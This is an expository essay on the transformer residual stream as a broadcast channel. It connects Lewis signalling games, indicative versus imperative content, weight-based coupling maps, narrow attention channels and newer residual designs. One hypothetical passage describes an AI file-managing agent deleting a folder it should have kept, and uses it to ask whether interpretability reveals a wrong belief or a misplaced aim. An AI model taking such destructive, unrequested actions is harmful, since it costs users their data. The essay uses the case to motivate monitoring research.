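# The transformer residual stream as a broadcast: what a signal means when many components read it

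## What the residual stream is and what a signalling game is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As it processes a text, a transformer keeps one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word. Every part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it, so a part in one layer can affect a part in another only through the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel, and this description has become standard in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

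When a component writes a signal into the residual stream, we can ask what the signal means. The signalling game, which David Lewis published in his 1969 book *Convention*, is a simple philosophical model of how signals acquire meaning. Lewis's basic game has one sender and one receiver, but a vector in the residual stream can have many readers, which may use it in different ways.

Suppose a text contains the name "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, the word "Harry" again. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some, called previous-token heads, mostly copy from the position just before. At "Potter", one of these heads adds to the stream a vector that depends on "Harry". In a later layer, an induction head working at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" because of that vector, and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Elhage and colleagues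 found this mechanism in two-layer models, and it also occurs in larger ones. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the weights of all the heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, and found that one previous-token head had the strongest connection of this kind to every induction head.

The same vector could also affect a neuron, a much simpler component that works at only one position. Some neurons respond to a particular sequence of tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out that they can do this only if heads copy nearby earlier tokens into the stream. Suppose a neuron at "Potter" fires only if the stream there contains both "Potter" and the previous-token head's vector for "Harry".

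That vector could be interpreted in three ways. It could represent the fact that the word before this one is "Harry". The induction head's use of it suggests an instruction to attend here whenever the current word is "Harry", and the neuron's use of it suggests an instruction to fire if the word here is "Potter". Each interpretation fits the behaviour of at least one component, and it isn't obvious that anything about the network makes one of them right and the others wrong.

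### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector of *d* numbers; in GPT-2 small, *d* is 768. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and 144 heads in all.

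Every head and every neuron adds to the same vector. The stream that a layer receives at position i is therefore a sum:

x_i = embedding of token i + vector for position i + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here c runs over the earlier components, and Δ_c(i) is what component c wrote at position i. (Some newer models handle position inside the attention heads and drop the second term.) A later component can't overwrite an earlier term and can cancel it only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

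An attention head multiplies the stream by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors at each position: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. To compute the head's output at position i, the network takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to i, and divides by a constant. The results are scores. A function known as softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them so that they sum to one, which gives the attention weights A_ij. The head then averages the values by these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns the average into a vector of the stream's own size:

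Δ_head(i) = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

A vector in the stream can enter a later head through the query, key or value. In the query or key, it changes where the head attends, and in the value, it changes what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head in the example depends on K-composition, because the previous-token head's vector enters the key at "Potter", and that key matches the query from the later "Harry".

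A neuron is simpler. It takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed vector of input weights, a = r·x, and passes the result through a function g that is near zero for negative inputs. It then adds g(a)w to the stream, where w is another fixed vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

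Transformers rescale the stream before each component takes its input, a step called layer normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, follows the usual practice of folding most of this step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only a scale factor that varies with the input. The sum above stays exact, but how much a component gets from one term depends a little on the size of all the others.

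A *direction* is a unit vector u in the residual stream, and its *amplitude* is u·x, the projection of the stream x onto u. A *writer* is a component that adds a vector to the stream. A *reader* is a later component whose input weights respond to a direction.

One write can affect two readers differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a head writes 2u at some position, raising the amplitude of u there by 2. A neuron whose input weights r satisfy r·u = 0.5 has its input raised by 1. If the input would otherwise have been −0.6, it is now 0.4, and the neuron fires. A later head has a query for which each unit of u in the key adds 1.5 to the score. The score for this position rises by 3, so its attention weight relative to any other position grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. If ten positions had equal scores before, this one's share of the attention rises from 10%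 to 69%. Both readers received the same amplitude, so the difference between the two effects came entirely from their weights.

### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis's model starts with two players, a sender and a receiver. Skyrms (2008) sets out the standard version in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Nature picks a state of the world, and the sender observes it and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 if not, so their interests coincide completely. The degree to which sender and receiver gain from the same outcomes is their *common interest*.

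Take two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, so there are four of them. A receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal, and there are four of those as well. The expected payoffs, which are the same for both players, look like this:

| Sender's strategy | Signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | Signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
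|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the sixteen combinations earn the full payoff, and Lewis called each of these a *signalling system*. A player who changes strategy alone in a signalling system always does worse. The two systems use the signals in opposite ways and have the same payoff, so what a signal means depends on which system the players have ended up in, not on the signal itself. The game also has *pooling equilibria*, in which the sender's signal does not depend on the state and the receiver's act does not depend on the signal. The signal then carries no information, but neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

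Lewis's players were rational people with beliefs about each other, an assumption that would fit attention heads poorly. Skyrms showed that the model doesn't need it. In his evolutionary version, a strategy becomes more common in a population when it does better than average. With two equally likely states, almost every initial mix of strategies ends up in a signalling system. If one state is much more likely than the other, some populations get stuck in pooling. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, add that other kinds of trial and error, such as reinforcement learning, can also stabilise signals, and that sender and receiver may be parts of one organism. They also warn, in a point that applies to neural networks, that a chain of causes isn't automatically a sender-receiver system and that not everything downstream of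 a supposed signal is a receiver.

Suppose the players have settled on the signalling system in the top left corner of the table. Signal 1 can then be translated as "state 1 holds" or, just as naturally, as "do act 1". The sender sends it in state 1 and in no other state, so it raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 1. The receiver responds to it with act 1 and never does act 1 otherwise, so it also raises the probability of act 1 from ½ to 1. The signal persists because it brings act 1 together with state 1, and since this explanation depends equally on the state and the act, it doesn't favour either translation.

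Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. One lantern can be translated as "they are coming by land" or as "prepare for an attack by land". If the sexton hangs one lantern by mistake and Paul Revere prepares for the wrong attack, then the signal was a false statement on the first translation and a bad order on the second, but the events and the harm are the same on both.

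### Stating and directing

Philosophers call these readings *indicative content*, which describes how things are and can be correct or incorrect, and *imperative content*, which directs an act that a receiver may or may not carry out. Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content gives a central role to the users of a signal (she calls them consumers), introduced the term *pushmi-pullyu representation* for a signal that does both at once. On this view, signal 1 has both contents, so there is no need to choose between them. Lewis thought that one could often choose by asking whether the sender or the receiver has more discretion, but neither has any in the basic game.

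Interpretability researchers already use both idioms, usually without comment. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes inhibition heads in the imperative, saying that such a head "tells a mover head to avoid attending to certain tokens". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, come closer to Millikan. They studied how language models of three to four billion parameters pick up arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", from examples in a prompt. In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, they found a direction whose amplitude at the end of the prompt is about +18 if labels repeat and about −21 if none does. When they added the direction to prompts without repeats, later heads shifted attention away from the first token, where they usually attend, and towards the labels. Their glossary defines it as a direction that "signals that some label has repeated, and opens the read", which covers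 both the state of the prompt and what other components then do.

The *informational content* of a signal is how it changes the probabilities of states and acts. Its *functional content* is the state or act whose link with the signal explains why the signalling practice persists. The two agree in the two-state game, but they can differ when the sender cannot distinguish some states of the world. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe an animal whose senses cannot tell a nutritious fly from a drifting speck. The informational content of its sensory signal is "fly or speck", but the functional content is "fly", because only flies explain why snapping at such things benefits the animal.

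Both notions make sense with a single receiver. With several, there is a third possibility: a signal might have only *reader-relative content*, with different contents for different readers and none of its own. On this view, the vector at "Potter" has one content for the induction head and another for the neuron, but no content independent of them.

### Why the difference matters for AI

Suppose an AI agent managing a company's files deletes a folder it should have kept, and researchers find a direction in its residual stream whose amplitude rose just beforehand. If the direction records that the folder is a duplicate, the agent had a fact wrong, and fixing the problem means finding out why the component that wrote it did so when there was no duplicate. If the direction instead sets the aim of freeing disk space, better information about duplicates won't change that aim, and the agent may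 well delete something else. Monitoring would also differ, because a record should be checked against the folder and an aim against what the user asked for.

Researchers run experiments of both sorts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they had a language model navigate a grid and decoded from its activations a map of where it took things to be. An agent with a wrong map can miss its goal while pursuing it sensibly, and an observer may not be able to tell this from a lack of interest in the goal by behaviour alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments of the other sort. The researchers edited what they took to be a game-playing network's plans, which made the network form and carry out worse plans than it otherwise would have.

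The two are easier to keep apart when someone has designed the network to separate them. The model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which predicts what an agent will do, has separate channels for the agent's beliefs and desires, and its designers could edit one while holding the other fixed. The residual stream has no such labelled channels, which makes edits to it harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the researchers edited the part of the stream that seemed to encode a language model's beliefs, to test whether its predictions would change to match. But that part also represents the probabilities for the next token, and so what the model is about to do. A change in the output might therefore have come from altering those probabilities alone. To address this, the researchers had to run a further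 experiment in which they changed the beliefs but kept the implied prediction the same.

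## In what sense the residual stream is a broadcast

A *broadcast* is a single signal that several receivers can pick up and that the sender cannot vary from receiver to receiver. For example, radio listeners can each set their own volume, but the station cannot play them different songs.

Other ways of communicating lack one or more of these features. On an addressed line, such as a telephone call, the caller can tell different friends different things. In a relay chain, each person passes the message to the next, so every link has a single receiver and the message can change on the way. A phone mast receiving calls from many handsets is the reverse of a broadcast, with many senders and one receiver.

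In a simple layered neural network, the first layer's output reaches the third only after the second has transformed it. In a transformer, what a head writes in layer 1 remains a separate term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, and a head in layer 9 receives that term directly. Many later components can therefore read each write. But each of them receives the sum of many writes, so the stream as a whole is many-to-many.

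The sum does not show which component contributed what. If one head writes 2u and another writes 3u, where u is a direction in the residual stream, later components receive the same thing as if a single head had written 5u. They can respond to the direction and amplitude of the signal but not to which component wrote it, unless only one component writes in that direction.

### Private messages inside a broadcast

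The information theorist Thomas Cover gave the standard mathematical account of broadcasting in a 1972 paper, *Broadcast Channels*. A sender chooses an input x, and two receivers get outputs y₁ and y₂ with probabilities p(y₁, y₂ | x). The outputs can differ because one receiver may be further away or have a noisier connection. The sender may want to deliver a common message to both receivers and a private message to each, and Cover asked what combinations of rates are possible.

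One of Cover's examples is a speaker of Spanish and Dutch with two listeners, one who understands only Spanish and one who understands only Dutch. If each language has 2²⁰ words (about a million) and the speaker says one word per second, speaking only Spanish gives the Spanish listener 20 bits per second and the Dutch listener nothing. Dividing the time equally between the languages gives each listener 10 bits per second. Both listeners can also tell which language each word belongs to, so the speaker can use the order of the languages to send them a common message at up to one bit per second, in addition to the private messages in the words.

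The sender of a broadcast can't vary the signal by receiver, but receivers may extract different parts of it and so get different information.

A reader's input weights determine what it extracts from the residual stream. If those weights form the matrix R, a write Δ changes the reader's input by RΔ, and any part of Δ that R maps to zero has no effect on that reader. In GPT-2 small, each head's query, key and value matrices turn 768 numbers into 64, so each matrix maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that layers can therefore send different information to different layers by writing in different subspaces, or sets of directions.

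### Sharing the stream and sharing a direction

Take a stream with only three dimensions and a head that writes (2, 1, 0). Five neurons read it:

| Reader | Input weights | Input from the write |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 |
| E | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A and B read the same stream but have no direction in common. If the head writes (5, 1, 0) instead, A's input rises to 5 and B's stays at 1. If they were the only readers, the head could in effect send each one an independent message.

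A and D read the same direction with opposite signs, so no write can change what one receives without changing what the other receives. Suppose the amplitude of this direction is positive when the text is in French and negative when it is in English. A fires on positive amplitudes and makes French words more likely, and D fires on negative amplitudes and makes English words more likely. When the amplitude is 2, A fires and D doesn't. We could say that the signal means "this text is French", "produce French words" or "don't produce English words". Only this kind of sharing raises the question of whether a signal has the same content for all its readers.

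C is an intermediate case, since its input is always the sum of A's and B's. The head can raise A's input to 5 and hold C's at 3 by writing (5, −2, 0), but B's input then falls to −2. In general, a suitable write can change one reader's input without affecting the others' if and only if that reader's weights are not a linear combination of theirs. With all five neurons present, only E meets this condition.

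A component that writes to the residual stream can't independently set the input of every neuron that reads it, because real models have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but at most 768 sets of input weights can be linearly independent in its 768-dimensional stream. In practice, a writer can still affect one neuron and not another, because a small change in input may not be enough to make a neuron fire.

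The writer also matters. A head in GPT-2 small can vary its output in up to 64 dimensions, whereas a neuron writes only multiples of one vector. If the writer in the example were a neuron, its contributions to A and B would always be in the ratio 2:1. Both would then read a single direction, the one in which the neuron writes, even though their input weights are perpendicular.

The puzzle about the vector at "Potter" arises only if the induction head and the neuron read the same part of it. The previous-token head might instead write "Harry" in one set of directions that only the induction head's key matrix reads and in another that only the neuron reads. These would be two signals with one receiver each, and Lewis's game would apply to each separately. One could be a description and the other an instruction without any conflict. Wang asks whether transformer components in general share channels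 in a "broadcast" style or tend to use more private ones, and only measurement can answer that.

### Limits of the comparison

A write reaches only components that come later in the computation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they don't receive one another's output. In most current models, the MLP runs after the heads in its layer and reads what they have just written. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, note that in models such as Google's PaLM, the MLP instead reads only the stream from before its own layer. Only the unembedding matrix reads what the last MLP writes.

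What a component writes also stays at one position. Neurons at other positions can receive it only through an attention head, which scales and transforms it and writes the result as a new vector at their position. The stream therefore works like a broadcast only within a position.

Normalisation links readers that otherwise have nothing in common. In most current models, it divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. For (2, 1, 0) this is about 1.29, so the five neurons would receive 1.55, 0.77, 2.32, −1.55 and 0. Suppose another component adds 4 in the third dimension, which only E reads. The root mean square rises to 2.65 and A's input falls from 1.55 to 0.76, although no component has written in A's direction. The inputs to B, C and D shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between the four inputs don't change. Some neurons in trained models work mainly by changing this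 factor.

Finally, signals in the stream interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about 100 to one, so they cannot all write in perpendicular directions. Networks appear to handle this through *superposition*, using many directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, a component that reads one direction also picks up a little of the others.

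Wang shows that the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so a typical cosine in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. A signal of amplitude 10 therefore leaks about 0.36, positive or negative, into the input of a neuron that reads an unrelated direction with weights of length one. A hundred such signals together typically add or subtract about 3.6. That may be enough to change what the neuron does, but Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that not everything downstream of a signal is a receiver, and it would be odd to call this neuron a receiver of all hundred.

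### Designs that give readers different inputs

In the standard design, every earlier write enters every later component's input with the same weight. Several recent designs change this, and some large models already use them. The broadcast description could fit these designs less well if they let a writer send a shared direction to one reader and withhold it from another.

In *MUDDFormer*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave each layer four inputs instead of one, reasoning that a single shared vector becomes a bottleneck in deep models. The queries, keys, values and residual path each get their own weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and the network recomputes the weights at every position. In a model of 405 million parameters, the standard design had a perplexity of 11.68 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Recomputing the weights at every position but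 using one mixture for all four inputs reduced it to 11.09, and using separate mixtures reduced it to 10.83. The second improvement suggests that queries, keys and values benefit from different inputs.

In MUDDFormer, an earlier layer's output can reach a later layer's keys with a large weight and its values with a small one. The network computes these weights from the state of the stream just before the later layer, so the earlier layer doesn't set them. Each weight multiplies the earlier layer's whole output and can't reduce one direction while leaving the rest unchanged.

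*Attention residuals* go further and drop the running sum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, who belong to the team behind the Kimi models, argued that adding everything with equal weight makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, a layer attends to earlier outputs much as a head attends to earlier positions. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, writes the input at reading point t as

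h_t = Σ_i α_{t,i} o_i, where α_{t,i} = softmax_i(q_t · norm(o_i))

Here o_i is the output of an earlier attention or MLP layer (or the token embedding), and q_t is a query that the model learns for that reading point. To save memory, larger models add up the outputs of neighbouring layers and attend to the sums. According to Su, Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, so a layer attends to at most nine sources, including the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the same mechanism, with four transformer layers per block.

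This removes some of the anonymity of the standard stream. If two blocks write the same direction with the same amplitude, a later layer can weight one more than the other, so a direction's effect could depend on which block wrote it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which gives each reading point several sets of weights, calls the earlier outputs "individually addressable". The reading layer does this addressing by selecting among sources, unlike on an addressed line, where the sender selects the receiver.

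Still, the equation gives a writer an indirect way to favour one reader, because o_i supplies both the vector to be read and the key that determines its weight. Suppose an output contains 2u and two later layers both read u. The output could also contain a component that matches one layer's query and opposes the other's, so that the output scores 2 at one and −2 at the other. If the only competing source scores 0 at both and contains no u, the output's weights at the two layers are 88% and 12%. The layers then receive u with amplitudes of about 1.76 and 0.24 before normalisation, whereas both would receive 2 in a standard transformer.

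So the third condition for a broadcast can fail between layers that use attention residuals. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In Kimi K3, the key for a completed block is the sum of everything that about a dozen layers wrote, and any one component controls only a small part of it. Su also found that attention over sources can be fairly broad. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model with eight blocks, the last reading point used the equivalent of 3.6 equally weighted sources out of nine. Without blocks, it used the equivalent of 19 out of 49.

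*Hyper-connections*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, let the writing layer influence where its output goes. They replace the residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. For each layer, one set of weights combines the streams into an input, a second distributes the layer's output among them, and a matrix mixes the streams as they pass to the next layer. In the notation of Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, the update is

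x_{l+1} = H_res x_l + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x_l)

where F is the attention or MLP layer and the rows of x_l are the streams.

Suppose there are two streams with no mixing between them, and a layer writes Δ to them with weights 1.8 and 0.2. A later layer that reads the streams with weights 0.9 and 0.1 receives 1.64Δ, while one that reads them with weights 0.1 and 0.9 receives 0.36Δ. The writing layer could swap these two amounts by swapping its weights.

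Of these designs, this one comes closest to letting a layer address a signal to particular later layers, but the addressing is very coarse. Four streams must serve all the later layers, and each stream is still a broadcast that any of those layers can read. In DeepSeek's version, mHC, the reading weights come from a sigmoid and never reach zero, so no stream is completely closed to any layer.

Xie and colleagues developed mHC because the original hyper-connections became unstable in large models. In a 27-billion-parameter model, repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to about 3,000. mHC requires the mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to one, which reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 models use this design.

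In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. Each attention or MLP layer read from the equivalent of about two of the four streams and wrote to slightly fewer. Two streams dominated reading at 32 of the 44 reading points in the first 22 layers, and the other two dominated at 36 of the 42 later points. Keeping only the two largest reading or writing weights at each point raised perplexity by 12–14%, so the weaker connections still mattered.

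At a given layer, on average, about 87% of the tokens in a text shared a dominant stream for reading, and about 90% shared one for writing. This suggests that the routing depends more on the layer than on what the layer is writing. A fixed routing weight is largely compatible with the broadcast picture. It scales a signal for a particular reader by a constant factor, as the reader's own input weights already do, and it doesn't allow the same direction to mean "French" to one reader and "English" to another. For that, the weights would have to change with the input. They can in mHC, but for the mixing matrices, at least, the changes seem to matter little. When Zhao and colleagues fixed each matrix in the first 22 layers at its average, perplexity rose by only 0.2%, compared with 41% when they removed the mixing there.

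Training may also lead to other arrangements. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Alimaskina and colleagues on much smaller models with hyper-connections, in which one stream came to dominate and the network behaved more like an ordinary transformer. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, so the training setup determines how the streams divide the work.

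It is unclear how much of the common stream a network needs. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari et al., 2026) kept the ordinary stream and added a memory that each layer searches with its own query. At 1.5 billion parameters, this design had a perplexity of 9.15, compared with 9.25 for mHC, 9.26 for attention residuals and 9.48 for a standard transformer. In smaller models, interrupting the ordinary stream so that layers received only what they retrieved from memory gave worse results than a standard transformer. This is evidence that the memory can't replace the stream. Another mechanism might, since attention residuals have no running sum across the whole network and still beat the standard transformer.

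In all these designs, the heads within a layer still share their inputs. In mHC and attention residuals, every head in an attention layer gets the same input, and so does every neuron in an MLP layer. MUDDFormer separates the inputs for queries, keys and values, but all the heads in a layer share the same four mixtures. If two heads in one layer read the same direction in their keys, both receive it with the same amplitude at every position, and no earlier component can change that amplitude for only one of them.

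## How many components read what one component writes

In GPT-2 small, the output of a first-layer head reaches 132 later heads, 36,864 neurons and the unembedding matrix. Many of these components may barely respond to it because their input weights are nearly perpendicular to it. Wang measured how well the writer and reader match in every possible pair, using only the weights of seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

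### Measuring connections from the weights

Let W be the matrix that determines what one component can write, and R the matrix through which a later component reads. Wang's *coupling coefficient* for the pair is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, this is the same as a score that Elhage and colleagues had applied by hand to a few heads in small models. An equivalent form makes it easier to interpret:

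C² = Σ_{k,l} p_k q_l cos²θ_{kl}

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ_{kl} is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a writer puts 90% of its squared weight on one direction and 10% on a second, perpendicular one. If a reader has the same shares on those directions, C² is 0.82. If the reader's shares are reversed, C² is 0.18, even though both components use the same two directions. When the writer and reader are both neurons, each has one direction, so C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them.

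C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so its chance level is the same as theirs, 1/d, for every kind of pair. In GPT-2 small, this makes C about 0.036. Wang also derived the standard deviation that random orientation would produce. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, about 2% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above chance and about 2% lie as far below. Training changes this completely:

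| Input of the later head | Pairs well above chance | Pairs well below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Wang calls the pairs in the last column *avoidant* because the later head's input directions are closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's output than expected by chance. In all seven models, avoidant pairs outnumber strongly coupled ones for values but not for keys or queries. Wang leaves the reason open. Judging from the weights alone, a typical head in these models is better placed to change where later heads attend than what they copy.

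Most pairs of neurons have cosines close to what chance would produce, but far more pairs have large cosines than chance can explain. If the directions were random, about 14 of the 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small would have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more. Wang found 140,927, an average of about four later neurons for every neuron outside the last layer. In 2,066 pairs the cosine is at least 0.5, and on ordinary text the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

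### From couplings to a count of readers

Nearly half of all possible channels between heads have a coupling well above chance, so Wang used a stricter test to decide which ones count as connections. The test compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. A pair's score is its distance from the group's median C, divided by a measure of spread that extreme values don't inflate. Wang set the threshold so that at most about 5% of the selected channels should be false discoveries.

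GPT-2 small has 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has three possible channels (key, query and value), which makes 28,512 channels in all. The test selects 1,051 of them, or 3.7%. These connect 717 pairs of heads, so on average a head outside the last layer has 5.4 readers among the 72 later heads that could read it.

Most of the heads with many readers are in layers 0 and 1, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly read from other heads. Distance doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since the test links 6.4% of pairs of heads in adjacent layers and 12.5% of those eleven layers apart. Layer 0 is an extreme case, as its heads mostly don't couple to the heads of layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly to those of layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding matrix.

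The average of 5.4 depends heavily on the threshold. It would be more than 40 with the looser standard of two standard deviations above chance. The stricter test finds only pairs that stand out from other trained pairs, so it could miss readers that do respond to a write.

C is also counted for whole heads, and a head's readers may each use different dimensions of its output. A head with twenty readers might be broadcasting one signal to all of them or sending a separate signal to each, and C would be the same in both cases.

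### Removing heads and directions

To test whether the map reflects how the model works, Wang used a standard algorithm to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into communities with many internal connections. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The model can predict the second block only by copying from the first, so the difference in prediction loss between the two blocks measures how well it copies.

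Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this difference. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so some of the other heads identified from the weights also matter for copying. Freezing the corresponding communities in five other models removed at least 86%, but in one of them, GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets removed nearly as much.

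This experiment removes whole heads, but one by Wang comes closer to testing a shared direction. For each direction in the stream, Wang added up its squared couplings with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two most strongly related to a token's position, compared with its identity, because copying depends on position. Removing these two dimensions at the input of every layer eliminated 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest with a 4,096-dimensional stream. Removing two random dimensions eliminated at most 3%.

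These two directions are good candidates for broadcast signals, since so many heads can write and read them. But removing them also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. An increase of 8 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3,000, so the Pythia models lost much more than the ability to copy. Because the deletion affects every reader at once, it can't show which of them depended on the signal.

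Wang acknowledges that the weights show which connections are possible, but not which ones carry a signal when the model processes a particular text.

### Narrow channels

Other researchers started from connections they already knew the model used. Many studied *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model completes text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small correctly favours "Mary". Its mover heads copy a name from the context, and its inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to "John", the name that occurs twice.

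*Talking Heads* found that the score for whole heads was little use here, because heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. The paper then used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into 64 parts, each writing in a single direction. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with a mover head in layer 9. Deleting only the highest-scoring part of an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%. The connection from a head that detects repeated tokens to the inhibition heads used two directions. The paper found no equally narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, the connection that Wang's map recovers most clearly.

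The score for whole heads could miss a narrow channel. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions with equal strength, and they share one direction while the rest are randomly aligned. C is then 0.039, compared with 0.036 by chance. This is about eight standard deviations above chance, but the median query coupling among the above-chance pairs is 18 standard deviations above. A perfect one-dimensional connection could therefore go unnoticed among ordinary trained pairs, so Wang's map may omit some real readers.

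*Talking Heads* measured how many dimensions a signal occupies, not how many components read it, and a narrow channel can still have many readers. Once the researchers knew which part of a head carried the inhibition signal, they could look for other heads that used the same pathway, and this recovered most of the known IOI circuit from the weights. They also report that their choice of mover head made little difference. Several mover heads may well read the same direction, which would make the signal a broadcast.

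Franco and Crovella have developed a way to find narrow signals on individual prompts. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), they found that heads in GPT-2 small often communicate through a few singular directions of the reading head. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, then looked for signals without which a head would not have attended where it did. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method. For a head that attends from position i to position j, they write the attention score before softmax as

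score = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

where u_k and v_k are paired directions for the query and key, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. Each earlier component contributes separately to x_i and x_j. Every combination of a component and a direction is therefore a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The candidates it had to remove are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

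Most of these signals used a single direction. On the IOI task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes (components at particular positions) and 154 signals, or about 1.8 signals per node. Deleting some of the signals often changed the model's performance on the task while barely changing the stream. This is better evidence that components read the signals than anything in the weights alone.

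However, 1.8 isn't a complete count of readers, even for one prompt. The method traces what determines attention, so it doesn't count neurons, or heads that copy a signal through their values. It also takes its directions from the reading head's weights, so if two heads read the same write along slightly different directions, it records two signals. Deciding whether they are one broadcast requires a further comparison. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages, the model reused many of the same components but often with different signals for each language, a difference that a map of which heads connect to which wouldn't show.

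Private channels are at least possible. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and found that it used only about a quarter of the stream's width. When Oskin installed two new components that communicated along a random direction, no other component was oriented to read that direction. So if trained components share a direction, it may not be for lack of space.

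### Path patching

*Path patching* tests whether one chosen component uses what another adds to the stream. It refines activation patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as replacing a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Activation patching changes the signal for all the component's readers, while path patching changes it only for the chosen reader.

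Suppose we want to know whether a mover head in layer 10 reads an inhibition head in layer 8:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store what every component writes. Call the inhibition head's write Δ.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, "Then, John and Mary went to the store. Anna gave a drink to", in which no name occurs twice. Store the inhibition head's new write, Δ′.
3. Return to the original prompt and give the mover head x − Δ + Δ′ as its input, where x is the original stream. Components between the two heads keep their stored outputs, so the change can reach the mover only directly.
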